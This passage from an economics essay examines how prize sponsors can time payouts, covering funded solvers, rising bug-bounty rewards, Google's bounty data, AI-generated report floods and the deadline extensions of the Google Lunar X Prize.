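A sponsor would find it very hard to copy such a schedule. The timing of the turns depends on two success rates, the chance that the problem is hard, the chance that an approach is valid, the cost of opening an approach and the discount rate. The previous section showed how badly experts can misjudge the first two. A sponsor who got the middle stretch wrong might encourage delay by raising the payout while the solver was still hopeful.

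### A funded solver who gains by delay

The solver in Wu's model wants to finish quickly. A solver living on the sponsor's money may not.

In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2005) study an entrepreneur who receives a flow of research funds and can divert them to private use. Success earns a reward but ends the funding. Suppose a sponsor grants $100,000 for a year's work that has a 20 percent chance of success. If no more money will follow, a prize of $500,000 makes honest work just as attractive as pocketing the grant. If the solver expects to pocket another $300,000 in later years if the problem stays unsolved, the prize has to be $800,000.

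In this setting the sponsor frontloads by making the future less attractive. Bergemann and Hege find that funding slows over time if the investor can observe how the entrepreneur uses the money. The draft, Bergemann and Hege (2001), explains that diverting the money produces no evidence against the project, so the entrepreneur can return next period and ask again with equally good prospects. As the project looks worse, the investor has less to offer as a reward for success, and can restore the incentive to work only by releasing money more slowly. If the investor can't observe how the money is used, it assumes that the entrepreneur worked and failed, and lowers its opinion of the project even if the money was diverted. This limits how long the entrepreneur can keep asking, and funding may start slowly and then speed up. In both cases funding stops sooner than it should.

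*Incentives for experimenting agents* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2013) examines a similar relationship in which the sponsor can't commit to future funding. The more money the solver expects after a failure, the more the sponsor must pay for honest work today. In the best equilibria, the solver works as hard as possible for an initial period, and then the relationship switches to the worst outcome the two sides can sustain. Expecting that outcome makes the solver less tempted to drag out the project.

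These results matter for a sponsor who combines a grant with a prize. An ordinary inducement prize pays nothing until the solver succeeds, so it gives the solver no reason to delay success to keep collecting money. Adding a monthly stipend to help poorer teams creates that reason, so the sponsor should probably fix the total stipend in advance.

### A solver who knows more about their own ability

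The sponsor may also be unable to tell a strong solver from a weak one. Halac and colleagues compare how long solvers of different ability should work on a project that may be infeasible. The best stopping time can rise and then fall as ability increases. For a solution worth $1 million, the solver in the running example, with a success rate of 0.5 a year, should give up after about 2.75 years. A solver with a rate of 0.25 should give up after about 1.6 years, and one with a rate of 2 after about 1.5 years. Stronger solvers have more to gain from each month of work, but their failures are also better evidence that the project is infeasible.

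If the sponsor knew the solver's ability, it could charge a fee at the outset and pay the full value of the solution on success, which would give the solver an incentive to work for the efficient length of time. If the sponsor could instead observe the work, it could pay by the hour. Halac and colleagues show that a problem arises only when the sponsor can observe neither ability nor work. It then offers two contracts, one for a strong solver and one for a weak solver. But a strong solver could take the weak solver's contract and profit from succeeding more often. To make this less attractive, the sponsor usually ends the weak solver's contract earlier than is efficient, while the strong solver works for the efficient time.

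A larger share of strong solvers in the pool can lower the average chance of success, because it gives the sponsor more reason to shorten the weak solvers' contract. The backloaded payout in the first table comes from the weak solver's contract, while the strong solver's contract can pay a constant bonus.

In *Learning from Failures*, Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2020) also separate the two types by the timing of payment. They find the sponsor should reward the more efficient solver early and the less efficient one at the very end of the experimentation stage. But production follows the research in their model, and the sponsor may want experiments to run too long instead of stopping them too soon. The direction of the error therefore depends on what happens after the discovery.

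Halac and colleagues also show that a sponsor can replace any bonus for success with an equivalent contract that pays an advance and charges a penalty for failure. Publishers similarly pay authors an advance and ask for it back if the book doesn't arrive. An advance could make the work possible for a solver without savings. But if the solver failed, the sponsor would have to recover money that may already be spent, and the main model doesn't account for this difficulty.

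### Paying for persistence after an early failure

All these solvers work on something new. A solver who already has a reliable method must also decide whether to risk trying another, and rewards for early success can discourage them from doing so. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) finds that the best incentives for trying new methods tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay for long-term success.

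Suppose a familiar method has a 50 percent chance of producing a useful result each year. A new method has a 40 percent chance in its first year. If it works, it has a 90 percent chance the next year, and if it fails, the researcher can return to the familiar method. Trying the new method first yields an average of 1.06 useful results over two years, compared with 1.00 for using the familiar method in both. A bonus for first-year results still favours the familiar method, because the new one is less likely to succeed that year. Paying the bonus for second-year results instead favours trying the new method, which raises the chance of success in that year from 50 to 66 percent.

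Manso adds that researchers need a commitment to long-term pay, job security and timely feedback. For company managers, this could mean generous payments on dismissal and stock options that they cannot cash in for years. An open prize offers no job security, but it can avoid punishing early failure by letting unsuccessful entrants try again. It can also avoid rewarding small early gains that the old method could produce.

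Late payment can also protect a sponsor from false results. Klein (2011), in *The Importance of Being Honest*, considers a solver who might fake a first success. In some cases the sponsor should reward later successes, even though it values only the first. An honest solver expects a real discovery to lead to more successes, so these rewards make honesty worthwhile. Similarly, if a prize's winning condition is easy to game, the sponsor could hold back part of the money until the method works on a second test.

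### Choosing the slope for a single solver

Wu's contracts are for one solver with no rivals, but a public prize is open to anyone, and the risk of losing to another team changes the value of waiting. The contracts also pay a share of the solution's value, which the sponsor has to estimate. If other research makes the solution less useful over time, a fixed dollar prize becomes a rising share of its value.

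Wu also leaves out deadlines. The comparison covers only contracts under which the solver keeps opening new approaches while continuing to work on existing ones. A payout that drops suddenly to zero might make the solver stop opening new approaches as the date gets near, and Wu's method can't handle that. The proof that a gradually falling share is best therefore doesn't show that it beats a deadline, an option Wu calls "eminently plausible".

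Within these limits, a designer can start by asking what the solver is likely to do wrong. If the main danger is that a capable team will give up, the payout should be nearly flat until the last stretch of work the sponsor wants, and high enough then to justify that work. A low opening offer followed by a steep rise would mostly encourage the team to delay.

If the team is more likely to spend years on a favourite method, the sponsor could reasonably offer a payout that starts high and falls slowly. But it may be cheaper to reduce the cost of exploration directly. In the case Wu plots, halving that cost would lower the smallest workable share from 59 to 29 percent. A sponsor who can verify at least some of the team's approaches could pay a modest sum for each documented attempt, including failures. It should pay only after each attempt and limit how many it pays for, or the payments will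 give the team a reason to prolong the project.

A sponsor who can't tell which danger is greater should probably offer a constant sum and concentrate on getting the amount right. The calculation above supports this only for a problem of known difficulty, and changing the payout over time may help more when failures are very discouraging. If the sponsor announces a falling payout, it should set the money aside under rules it can't later relax, because a solver who expects the original sum to be restored after a few years without a solution has no reason to hurry.

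## Payouts that rise until someone claims them

The payouts in the previous section rise slowly because a steep rise would reward a lone solver for waiting. When several people can solve the problem, anyone who waits may lose the money to a rival, so the sponsor can start low and raise the payout much faster. A sponsor with almost no idea of the cost can therefore find a payout that somebody will accept. Raising the payout this way is useful even when everyone is sure the problem can be solved, so it doesn't depend on solvers becoming more pessimistic as they fail.

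Suppose someone could solve a problem for $300,000, but the sponsor knows only that the cost is below $1 million. A fixed prize of $200,000 would be too small to get a solution, and a prize of $1 million would pay $700,000 more than the work costs. A payout that starts at $100,000 and rises by $50,000 a month reaches $300,000 after four months. How much the sponsor pays depends on how long solvers wait beyond that point.

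### Buying software flaws at a rising price

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) gives a detailed proposal for using this kind of payout to measure a program's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a vulnerability. A software company can show that this cost is at least $1,000 by offering $1,000 for every new vulnerability and fixing each one until the reports stop.

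But if the program is full of easy flaws, the company will pay $1,000 each for many that testers could have found for much less. Schechter therefore suggested raising the reward over time. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait long for a higher reward, because another tester will report the flaw once the reward exceeds their own cost of finding it. *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter 2002) describes the result as a market for defect reports, in which the price also measures the software's quality.

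*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a reward that starts at a minimum and grows until a tester reports a flaw, then drops back to the minimum and starts growing again. Only the first person to report each flaw gets the money, and minor flaws earn a fraction of the posted reward. An independent third party checks the reports and pays the testers, so the company can't use a report and then refuse to pay for it.

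In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and reaches $436 after 14 days without a claim. The text gives the rate of increase as $1 a day, which would produce only $114. The correct rate is $1 an hour (100 + 24 × 14 = 436), which Ozment uses when repeating the example in his doctoral dissertation, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (2007).

The sponsor can set a budget without knowing what flaws cost to find. If the reward grows at rate r for a total time T and testers claim it v times, the sponsor pays at most

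r × T + v × minimum reward

At $1 an hour, the growth adds up to $8,760 over a year, no matter when testers claim the rewards. If they find 30 flaws, the minimum rewards add $3,000, for a total of $11,760.

Ozment points out that this market is a reverse Dutch auction, with the software company as the only buyer. Sealed bids would need a closing date, and open bidding would need a pause after each offer, during which a tester might sell the flaw to criminals. With a rising reward, the tester can sell to the company at any moment.

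### How rivals limit waiting

Auction theory gives an exact answer for how long solvers wait in a simple case. Suppose n solvers can each deliver a solution immediately, at a cost that only they know. The costs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million. The payout rises from zero to $1 million, and the first solver to claim it gets the job. If everyone follows the best strategy, a solver with cost c claims when the payout reaches

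c + (1 - c)/n

where all amounts are in millions of dollars. The sponsor's average payment is 2/(n + 1).

| Solvers | Payout at which a $200,000 solver claims | Lowest payout that anyone would claim | Sponsor's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $600,000 | $500,000 | $667,000 |
| 5 | $360,000 | $200,000 | $333,000 |
| 10 | $280,000 | $100,000 | $182,000 |
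| 20 | $240,000 | $50,000 | $95,000 |

A solver with a cost of $200,000 and no rivals waits for the full $1 million. With one rival, the solver claims at $600,000. At that point, waiting for another $1,000 carries a 0.25 percent chance that the rival will claim first and the solver will lose a $400,000 profit. The expected loss from waiting is therefore $1,000, equal to the possible gain. With four rivals, the solver claims at $360,000.

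The average payment equals the average cost of the second-cheapest solver, which fits Schechter's argument about testers stepping in. It is also twice the average cost of the cheapest solver, so even in this ideal case half of the sponsor's money goes to profit.

A fixed prize would still be a worse deal for a sponsor who can wait. With five solvers, it would have to be about $602,000 to have a 99 percent chance of covering at least one solver's cost. The rising payout is always claimed eventually and costs $333,000 on average, but the solution comes later. The sponsor can avoid some of the delay by starting the payout at $200,000, because five solvers who follow the formula will claim nothing below that.

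The sponsor must also decide where to cap the payout. If a solution is worth $1 million, the best cap in this example is $500,000, however many solvers there are. With one solver, the cap turns the auction into a fixed offer. The sponsor gets a solution half the time, for an average gain of $250,000, compared with no gain if the payout can rise to $1 million. With two solvers, the cap increases the average gain from $333,000 to $417,000. With five, it adds only about $5,000.

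Finding another solver can be worth more to the sponsor than setting the best cap. With three solvers and no cap, the sponsor gains $500,000 on average, which is more than with two solvers and the best cap. Ozment cites a general result of this kind from auction theory and warns that a cap may also discourage people from entering.

Real solvers are less alike than those in the example. Ozment notes that testers in different countries will have different ranges of costs, so the tester with the lowest costs may not claim first. A solver may also misjudge the number of rivals. Someone who believes there is only one rival will wait for $600,000 even if there are four.

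*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models another way competition can affect bounties. A company offers a bounty to hackers who might otherwise attack it, while its own staff also search for the flaw. In some cases, the company should lower the reward as the number of cooperative hackers grows. In other cases, it should raise the reward at some points and lower it at others as that number grows.

### When the work comes before the claim

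In the auction example, only the winner has to pay for the work, but researchers have to do the work first and may end up with nothing to sell. Software testers face the same problem, because they spend time learning the product and searching it whether or not they find a flaw. Ozment treats this time as a cost of entering the auction.

This makes open research much more expensive to buy. Suppose five teams must each spend $200,000 and are equally likely to finish first. Each has a 20 percent chance of winning, so they break even only if the payout has reached $1 million when the winner finishes. In the auction, a solver with the same cost and four rivals would have claimed at $360,000. If the teams don't expect the payout to reach $1 million, some will stay out, leaving fewer rivals to discourage the rest from waiting for a higher payout.

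Teams also have to predict what the payout will be when they finish. If it rises by $25,000 a month and the work takes a year, a team should expect the payout to be $300,000 higher when it finishes than when it starts. The team can therefore start before the payout covers its costs, but only if it trusts the sponsor to follow the published schedule.

The sponsor can infer less about cost from the final price than it could in the auction. By the time a team has a solution, its spending can't be undone. A team that has spent $800,000 may claim a payout of $300,000 immediately if a rival is about to finish. A team that found the answer in a week may wait for $900,000 if nobody else is close. The price therefore depends on competition and luck as well as on how hard the problem was.

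Ozment suggests several ways to get people to enter despite these costs. The company could offer a large reward for the first few flaws, because testers who have learned the product can search for later ones with less effort. It could publicly credit the people who find flaws. It could also promise to continue until it has paid out a minimum sum or a minimum time has passed, and give the money to the third party in advance.

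Only part of this advice applies to a prize for a single research problem. The sponsor can give credit and set the money aside, but a single prize has no later rewards to justify the effort of learning the subject. A sponsor with several related problems could offer prizes for them one after another, so a team that loses the first can use what it learned on the next.

### Holding back a finished result

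A solver who already has the answer has no more work to pay for, and must decide only when to claim. Suppose the payout rises by $10,000 a month. Waiting another month gains the solver $10,000 if nobody else claims first, but risks the whole current payout. A patient solver should claim when

current payout = monthly increase / monthly chance that a rival claims

The table shows the effect for a solver who finishes when the payout is $300,000, if the schedule is capped at $1.5 million.

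| Chance each month that a rival claims | When the solver claims |
|---|---|
| 5% | Immediately, at $300,000 |
| 2% | After 20 months, at $500,000 |
| 1% | After nearly six years, at $1 million |
| 0% | After ten years, at $1.5 million |

Solvers will wait less if they need the money sooner or want credit for being first. But if only one team understands the problem, a sponsor who relies on a rising payout may end up paying that team more to withhold its solution for years.

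The payout should grow slowly relative to the risk that a rival will claim it first. If that risk is 2 percent a month, a payout that grows by 1 percent a month gives someone who has already solved the problem no reason to wait. If it grows by 3 percent, they should wait until it reaches its cap. A fixed dollar increase is safer than a fixed percentage because it becomes a smaller share of the payout over time.

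To measure how often people independently find the same flaw, Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for the 2007 dissertation and asked the people credited in them whether they had worked independently. Of 182 vulnerabilities with credited finders, 14, or about 8 percent, had at least two independent ones. This counts only people who reported a flaw while Microsoft was still working on a fix, which usually took less than three months. The figure could be too low because Microsoft may not have credited every later finder, or too high because Microsoft may have treated similar flaws as the same one.

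At that rate, the risk of rediscovery would do little to stop testers from waiting in Ozment's original example. An 8 percent chance over three months makes waiting unprofitable only if the reward grows by less than about 9 percent in that time, and the reward in the example grows by 24 percent on the first day. The reset discourages waiting much more, because a report of any other flaw sends the reward back to $100. A prize for one research problem has no such reset, so only the risk that a rival will solve the same problem first discourages waiting.

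Ozment also considers the case where flaws are so numerous and randomly distributed that testers almost never find the same one. A tester then need not fear rediscovery, and an increasing reward may not be useful.

AI could make independent rediscovery more common. Ozment lists the use of similar tools as one reason several people find the same flaw. Two teams recently reached nearly identical proofs about choosing among candidates, which suggests that something similar can happen in mathematics. If many solvers have access to the same AI model, anyone who gets an answer from it should expect others to get it soon. A sponsor could then raise the payout faster without giving solvers much more reason to delay their claims.

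Solvers can also remove the pressure by agreeing not to compete. If the five solvers in the auction example cooperated, they could wait for $1 million and share it, instead of accepting $333,000 on average. Ozment recommends keeping the exact number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it includes everyone. Anonymity also makes it harder to punish a member who breaks the agreement. If a sponsor wants teams to register so it can learn whether anyone is working on the problem, an independent third party should keep the names.

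The sponsor may cheat too. In a bug auction, a company could plant a flaw and have an accomplice report it to reset a large reward. A third party that holds the money and checks who claims it makes this harder, and Ozment expects the risk to the company's reputation to discourage it further.

### What happened when Google raised its bounties

Google's main bounty programme publishes a table of maximum rewards instead of a continuously rising price. In July 2024 it raised the largest reward for its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than a decade with no substantial change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the vulnerabilities reported in the 18 months before the increase with those reported in the six months after.

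The programme received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month, an increase of 37 percent. Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the average payment would bring in roughly 20 percent more reports (an elasticity of about 0.2). Google's total bill would then rise by 140 percent, because it would also pay twice as much for the reports it would have received anyway.

The response was much stronger for the most valuable flaws. Reports about the most sensitive products, where a flaw could have global impact, rose from about six in the 18 months before the increase to about 20 in the six months after it. The average payment for these flaws rose by 124 percent and the monthly number of reports rose tenfold, which gives an elasticity of about 7. These reports were few, so the elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 32. Reports of exceptional quality nearly quadrupled, from 1.5 to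 5.7 a month. The evidence that reports of severe flaws increased is weaker.

Higher rewards hardly changed the number of first-time participants each month, but a small group of newcomers was unusually productive. Experienced researchers found more of the most valuable flaws, although they did not drive the overall increase. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants come across flaws while doing other work and care little about the exact reward, while professional searchers go where the pay is best.

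This result suggests that a larger payout for a hard research problem may be worthwhile even if it attracts only a few more people, as long as they are well suited to the problem. It also suggests that the number of entrants is a poor measure of whether an increase has worked.

The study can't show how much of the change the money caused. Google announced a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, which may also have attracted attention. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, although the most valuable categories still grew. They also couldn't tell how many flaws there were to find, and six months may be too short to see the full effect on work that can take months.

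Google also raised its reward in a single jump, whereas the payouts in this section follow a schedule that solvers know in advance. The study therefore shows how people respond to a higher reward, but provides little evidence about whether they would hold back a finding if they expected another increase.

### Losing solvers to newer offers

A sponsor that waits for the payout to reach the right level may lose the solvers it already has. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examines 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Most programmes got a burst of reports in the first weeks, and discoveries then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme finds about 37 percent as many flaws in its twelfth month as in its first.

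Newer programmes drew some researchers away. Each additional programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports at existing programmes, depending on the statistical model. The drop was smaller for older programmes, which had probably already lost much of their early attention.

Later flaws earned more on average, but as a researcher found more flaws in the same programme, the chance of finding another fell faster than the rewards grew. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff kept rising slowly, so researchers had reason to move between programmes. However, Maillart and colleagues could not measure how many hours people spent searching, and the pattern could partly reflect limits on what one person can find in one piece of software.

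A rising payout depends on rivals to stop solvers from waiting. If interest fades after the launch, the risk of losing to a rival may be lowest just when the payout has become large, and the few remaining solvers can then hold out with less risk. A sponsor could respond by publicising the larger payout to people who haven't tried the problem. Maillart and colleagues similarly advise bounty programmes to recruit new researchers instead of concentrating on those who have already done well, because different people find different flaws. They also suggest temporarily raising rewards when a major software update creates new flaws to find.

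### When AI makes solutions cheap

AI has recently changed the cost of finding software flaws so quickly that sponsors have had to revise their offers. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, compared with about $17 million to 344 the year before. The total was a record, but the average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Apple limited how many flaws each researcher can report.

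Google paid a company record of over $17 million in bug bounties in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. It has since raised its top reward for Android to $1.5 million. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes the increase as part of an effort to direct researchers towards deep, complex flaws as AI-generated reports multiply.

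A reward that resets to a low minimum would adjust to such a fall in costs automatically, because testers with cheaper methods would claim it sooner. With a fixed table, the sponsor has to notice the change and update the prices. But a sponsor who starts a one-off research prize too high gets no later claims that could show the cost has fallen. This is a reason to start low where AI may have made a problem much easier, even if experts think the problem is expensive to solve.

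When solutions are easy to produce, a sponsor can also receive more than it can use. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, stopped paying after AI-assisted research produced findings faster than projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The Node.js project still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them without the programme's money. Lowering the reward might not solve this, since an AI-generated report may cost its sender almost nothing.

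Ozment's design includes a partial remedy, a small submission fee that covers the cost of checking a report. The minimum reward is at least as large as the fee, so a tester who reports a genuine flaw doesn't lose money, while someone who sends hundreds of worthless reports does. A research prize could use the same rule, with a fee based on how long an expert needs to check an entry. If checking takes weeks, the fee may be too high for poorer solvers, and the sponsor would do better to refund it for any entry that passes a quick first review.

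## Payouts that fall or expire

A sponsor who raises the payout until someone claims it has to keep the offer open for as long as that takes. Many sponsors instead set a deadline, when the payout drops to zero. A payout can also fall in steps, or by a small amount each month.

### Reasons to pay less for a late solution

A solution may lose value while the sponsor waits. If it is worth $1 million today and $200,000 less each year, a flat prize of $600,000 will be more than the solution is worth if it arrives more than two years from now. The sponsor can avoid overpaying by lowering the payout as the value falls.

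A falling payout also discourages solvers from putting off the work. A flat payout gives solvers no reason to hold back a finished result, but they may still delay the research if it is getting cheaper. Suppose a job costs $200,000 now, its cost halves each year, and the prize is $400,000. A solver with no rivals earns $200,000 by doing the job now and $300,000 by doing it next year. To remove this reason to wait, the sponsor has to lower the payout by more than $100,000 in the first year and more than $50,000 in the second. Wu gave a different reason for paying more early, which was that early approaches have longer to produce a solution.

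An end date also frees the sponsor's money. After four years of failed work in the running example, the chance that the problem is feasible has fallen to 12 percent, so the money might do more good elsewhere.

### What a deadline costs

Deadlines shut out solvers who are slow or start late. Suppose a problem is certainly feasible, but a team must spend two years building equipment before it has any chance of success. After that, the team succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year. It spends $100,000 a year throughout, has no rivals and stops at the deadline.

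| Deadline | Smallest prize that gets the team to start | Chance of a solution in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | $1.1 million | 22% |
| 3 years | $708,000 | 39% |
| 4 years | $516,000 | 63% |
| 6 years | $431,000 | 86% |
| 10 years | $404,000 | 98% |
| None | $400,000 | 100% |

With a four-year deadline, a $550,000 prize attracts a team that hears about it on the first day. An equally good team that hears about it a year later has three years left and would need $708,000 to enter, so it stays out. Moving the deadline from three years to six lowers the necessary prize by about 40 percent and more than doubles the chance of a solution.

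Even a large prize may not make up for a short deadline. The entrepreneur Robert Bigelow offered $50 million for a vehicle that could carry crews to his planned orbital habitats, but the offer expired in January 2010. The Space Review's *Google's moonshot* reports that Bigelow had concluded by 2006 that a winner was highly unlikely because of the tight schedule and a strict ban on government funding.

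### The Google Lunar X Prize

In September 2007, Google and the X Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions, offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a spacecraft on the Moon, travel 500 metres across the surface and send back video and images. According to the launch announcement on SpaceNews, the original rules reduced the first prize to $15 million after 31 December 2012 and ended the contest after 31 December 2014 "unless extended by Google and the X PRIZE Foundation". The announcement gave no conditions for an extension.

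Peter Diamandis, the foundation's founder, told The Space Review that the deadline was meant "to motivate earlier attempts". The competition also offered a $5 million second prize, to keep other teams working after somebody won, and $5 million in bonuses.

The first prize never fell to $15 million. As the first date approached without a likely winner, the organisers replaced the scheduled cut with a conditional one. Under the 2012 rules, quoted in *If Chang'e-3 Lands, Google Lunar X Prize Drops by 25%* (Cowing, 2012), the prize would fall to $15 million once a government mission explored the lunar surface. The foundation dropped this rule in late 2013, when China was about to trigger it. The prize's director wrote that the penalty "no longer served any useful purpose" (quoted in The Space Review's *As China goes to the Moon, prize teams stay in the race*).

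The deadline kept moving too.

| When the rule changed | Deadline for the first prize |
|---|---|
| 2007 (original rules) | End of 2012 for $20 million, end of 2014 for $15 million |
| 2009 | End of 2015 |
| December 2014 | End of 2016, if at least one team could document a scheduled launch by the end of 2015 |
| 2015 | End of 2017, for teams with a launch contract by the end of 2016 |
| August 2017 | 31 March 2018, for the completed mission |

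The Israeli team SpaceIL met the condition set in December 2014 by signing a launch contract. Google's *The space race is on* explains that the contract kept the contest open for every other team too.

Of the 33 original teams, 15 had dropped out by early 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The XPrize’s Lunar Deadline Looms*. Two years later 16 remained, and the foundation cut them to five finalists (SpaceNews, 2018). These were the only teams that had secured launch contracts, according to Drake's *India, Israel Officially in Race for First Private Moon Landing* (2017). So 17 teams left or merged with others, and 11 more were cut for lacking a launch contract.

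Money was the main obstacle. The prize's senior director told MIT Technology Review that in 2007 the organisers had expected launch contracts to cost less than they did (*Why getting back to the moon is so damn hard*). The 2008 financial crisis then made it harder to raise money, and in 2010 NASA shifted its focus away from the Moon, so the teams lost a likely customer. *The demise of the Google Lunar X Prize* (Physics Today, 2018) reports that by January 2018 SpaceIL and the Indian finalist TeamIndus had still not raised the more than $50 million that each needed. Moon Express and Synergy Moon were waiting for other companies to finish developing their rockets. The fifth finalist, Hakuto of Japan, had booked a place for its rover on TeamIndus's lander, but lost it when the Indian launch did not go ahead.

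On 23 January 2018 the foundation announced that no team would launch in time, and the prize expired unclaimed on 31 March. The foundation, now called XPRIZE, said that the teams and their parent companies had raised more than $300 million during the contest. That is 15 times the first prize, but it doesn't show how much of the money was raised because of the prize. The total covers all teams, not only the finalists, and includes government contracts. It also includes $90 million that Hakuto's parent company, ispace, had raised the month before for its own lunar missions.

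Several teams described the prize as a bonus. SpaceIL's business director called it "dessert", and the head of Moon Express called it "a sweetener". A university team at Penn State estimated that its mission would cost $60 million, so the planned $5 million cut equaled about 8 percent of its budget. A cut of that size gives a team little reason to hurry when its launch date depends on investors and rocket companies.

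### What the teams did next

SpaceIL's lander launched in February 2019, reached lunar orbit, and crashed in April after its main engine failed during the descent. XPRIZE gave SpaceIL $1 million from the foundation's own funds and put the lander's cost at $100 million, five times the first prize (XPRIZE, 2019). ispace has also reached lunar orbit twice and failed to land both times, most recently in June 2025 (*A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*, Scientific American). Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is due to launch ispace's next lander in 2028 (Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, 2026). NASA has added ispace's American branch to its pool of lunar lander suppliers (*ispace-U.S ready for CLPS contracts after being added to vendor pool*, Aerospace America, 2026).

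Some teams that left the competition early also kept working. In early 2015 Astrobotic, of Pittsburgh, said its Griffin lander would be ready by the end of 2016. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh’s lunar lander passes inspections. Next stop — the moon* (2026) reported that the company, now called Voyager Technology, was still preparing the lander for launch in October 2026. Intuitive Machines made the first private landing in 2024. XPRIZE's *Deep Tech + Exploration* says former competitors founded that company.

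That was more than 16 years after the announcement and almost six years after the prize expired, and a landing without the 500-metre drive would not have won. The organisers had allowed just over seven years. Extending the contest by a year or so at a time was therefore unlikely to produce a winner, though each extension may have looked reasonable given the teams' optimistic schedules. The contest provides no evidence on how solvers respond to a falling payout, because the payout never fell.

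### Why sponsors extend, and what it costs them

When a deadline arrives with the problem unsolved, the sponsor can often expect to gain by extending it. Suppose a solution is worth $30 million to the sponsor, the prize is $20 million, and one team has a 50 percent chance of finishing within six months. Extending the deadline then gains the sponsor $5 million on average compared with closing the contest. Solvers can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt the deadline from the start.

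That doubt can lead teams to finish late. Suppose a team can finish on time only by spending an extra $8 million, and would otherwise finish a year late. If it is sure the sponsor will close the contest on time, it spends the $8 million to win the $20 million prize. If it sees a 70 percent chance of an extension, hurrying adds only $6 million to its expected winnings, so it finishes late.

Each extension makes the next one more plausible. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told IEEE Spectrum that another change to the lunar deadline could make the deadlines of future prizes hard to take seriously. This was a bigger risk for the foundation than for Google, because the foundation runs many competitions. In 2017 it decided not to extend the deadline again, and it kept to that decision in early 2018, although some teams had indicated they would ask for a few more months.

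Refusing to extend the deadline made little difference. If the contest had stayed open until SpaceIL's landing attempt in April 2019, the first prize would still have gone unclaimed. SpaceIL would have earned $1.75 million for reaching lunar orbit, under a smaller award that XPRIZE had added in August 2017 (XPRIZE, 2017). But nobody could have known this in January 2018, and the decision would have looked much worse if the landing had succeeded.

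How much a sponsor loses by refusing to extend the deadline depends on how the work progresses. When success comes at a constant rate, as in the running example, a team that has worked for four years is no closer to a solution than one that has just started, and the years of failure make the problem look less feasible. But a team that has built and tested most of the hardware for a lunar lander needs much less time than a newcomer. The case for an extension is much stronger for that kind of work, provided the sponsor can verify what remains to be done.

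One famous prize succeeded because its sponsor extended the deadline. In 1919 the New York hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, to be completed within five years. Nobody won in that time, so Orteig extended the offer by another five years. Charles Lindbergh won in 1927, about three years after the first deadline. The extra time probably helped mainly because aircraft engines improved in the meantime. Orteig's single long extension also gave pilots less reason to wait for another extension than the lunar teams had.

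### Solvers who start late

A distant deadline may add little extra work. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Chasing Contests*, study a race in which a solver needs two breakthroughs to win a fixed prize before a fixed deadline. The leader already has one breakthrough but is present-biased, giving today's effort extra weight relative to anything that happens later. The chaser has no breakthroughs yet and no such bias. In equilibrium, the leader does nothing at first and then works until the end. The chaser starts at once but gives up if it hasn't made the first breakthrough by a certain date.

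Suppose a present-biased solver has no rivals and counts future gains and costs at 60 percent of their value. The prize is $500,000, work costs $100,000 a year, and each breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year. This solver works only in the last 1.6 years before the deadline. Until then, the cost of working now looks too high because there seems to be plenty of time left.

With a five-year deadline, the solver therefore idles for the first 3.4 years. The chance of success is 56 percent, compared with 92 percent for someone who works throughout. A deadline of 1.6 years would give the same 56 percent chance and free the sponsor's money much sooner. If the sponsor announces a two-year extension before the solver has started, the solver starts two years later.

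The unbiased solver who needs two breakthroughs, by contrast, quits if the first hasn't come by 2.2 years before the deadline, because the remaining time is too short to justify the cost. In a five-year contest where each solver ignored the other, there could be seven months in the middle when neither was working.

Rivalry changes these dates. Chen and Liu find that the leader starts earlier once the chaser has made a first breakthrough, though a stronger present bias weakens this effect, and that the pattern depends on having a fixed deadline. Their model assumes that everyone knows the problem is feasible. When solvers have to learn whether it is feasible as they work, the leader no longer starts late. The model is therefore a better guide to the last stage of a well-understood project than to a problem that may have no solution. The slow progress of the lunar teams does not confirm the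 model, because teams that are short of money look much like teams that are putting off the work.

### Paying several solvers by when they finish

A sponsor who needs more than one solution can pay each solver according to when they finish. Körpeoğlu (2015), in *Innovation and Crowdsourcing Contests*, considers a sponsor with a fixed budget who wants to minimise the total time the chosen solvers take. Solvers with more expertise have less work to do, and each solver can finish sooner by working harder. The best payment schedule depends on whether the sponsor can observe how hard they work.

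Suppose there are two solvers and the budget is $300,000. The stronger solver could finish in a year for $100,000. The weaker one has four times as much work to do, so finishing in a year would cost $400,000. Halving the time would double either solver's cost. The table shows the best arrangements for this example.

| What the sponsor does | Stronger solver | Weaker solver | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
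| Observes effort and pays each solver's cost | $100,000 for 1.0 year | $200,000 for 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Can't observe effort, pays more for an early finish | $176,000 for 1.2 years | $124,000 for 3.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Can't observe effort, pays both the same | $150,000 for 2.7 years | $150,000 for 2.7 years | 5.3 years |

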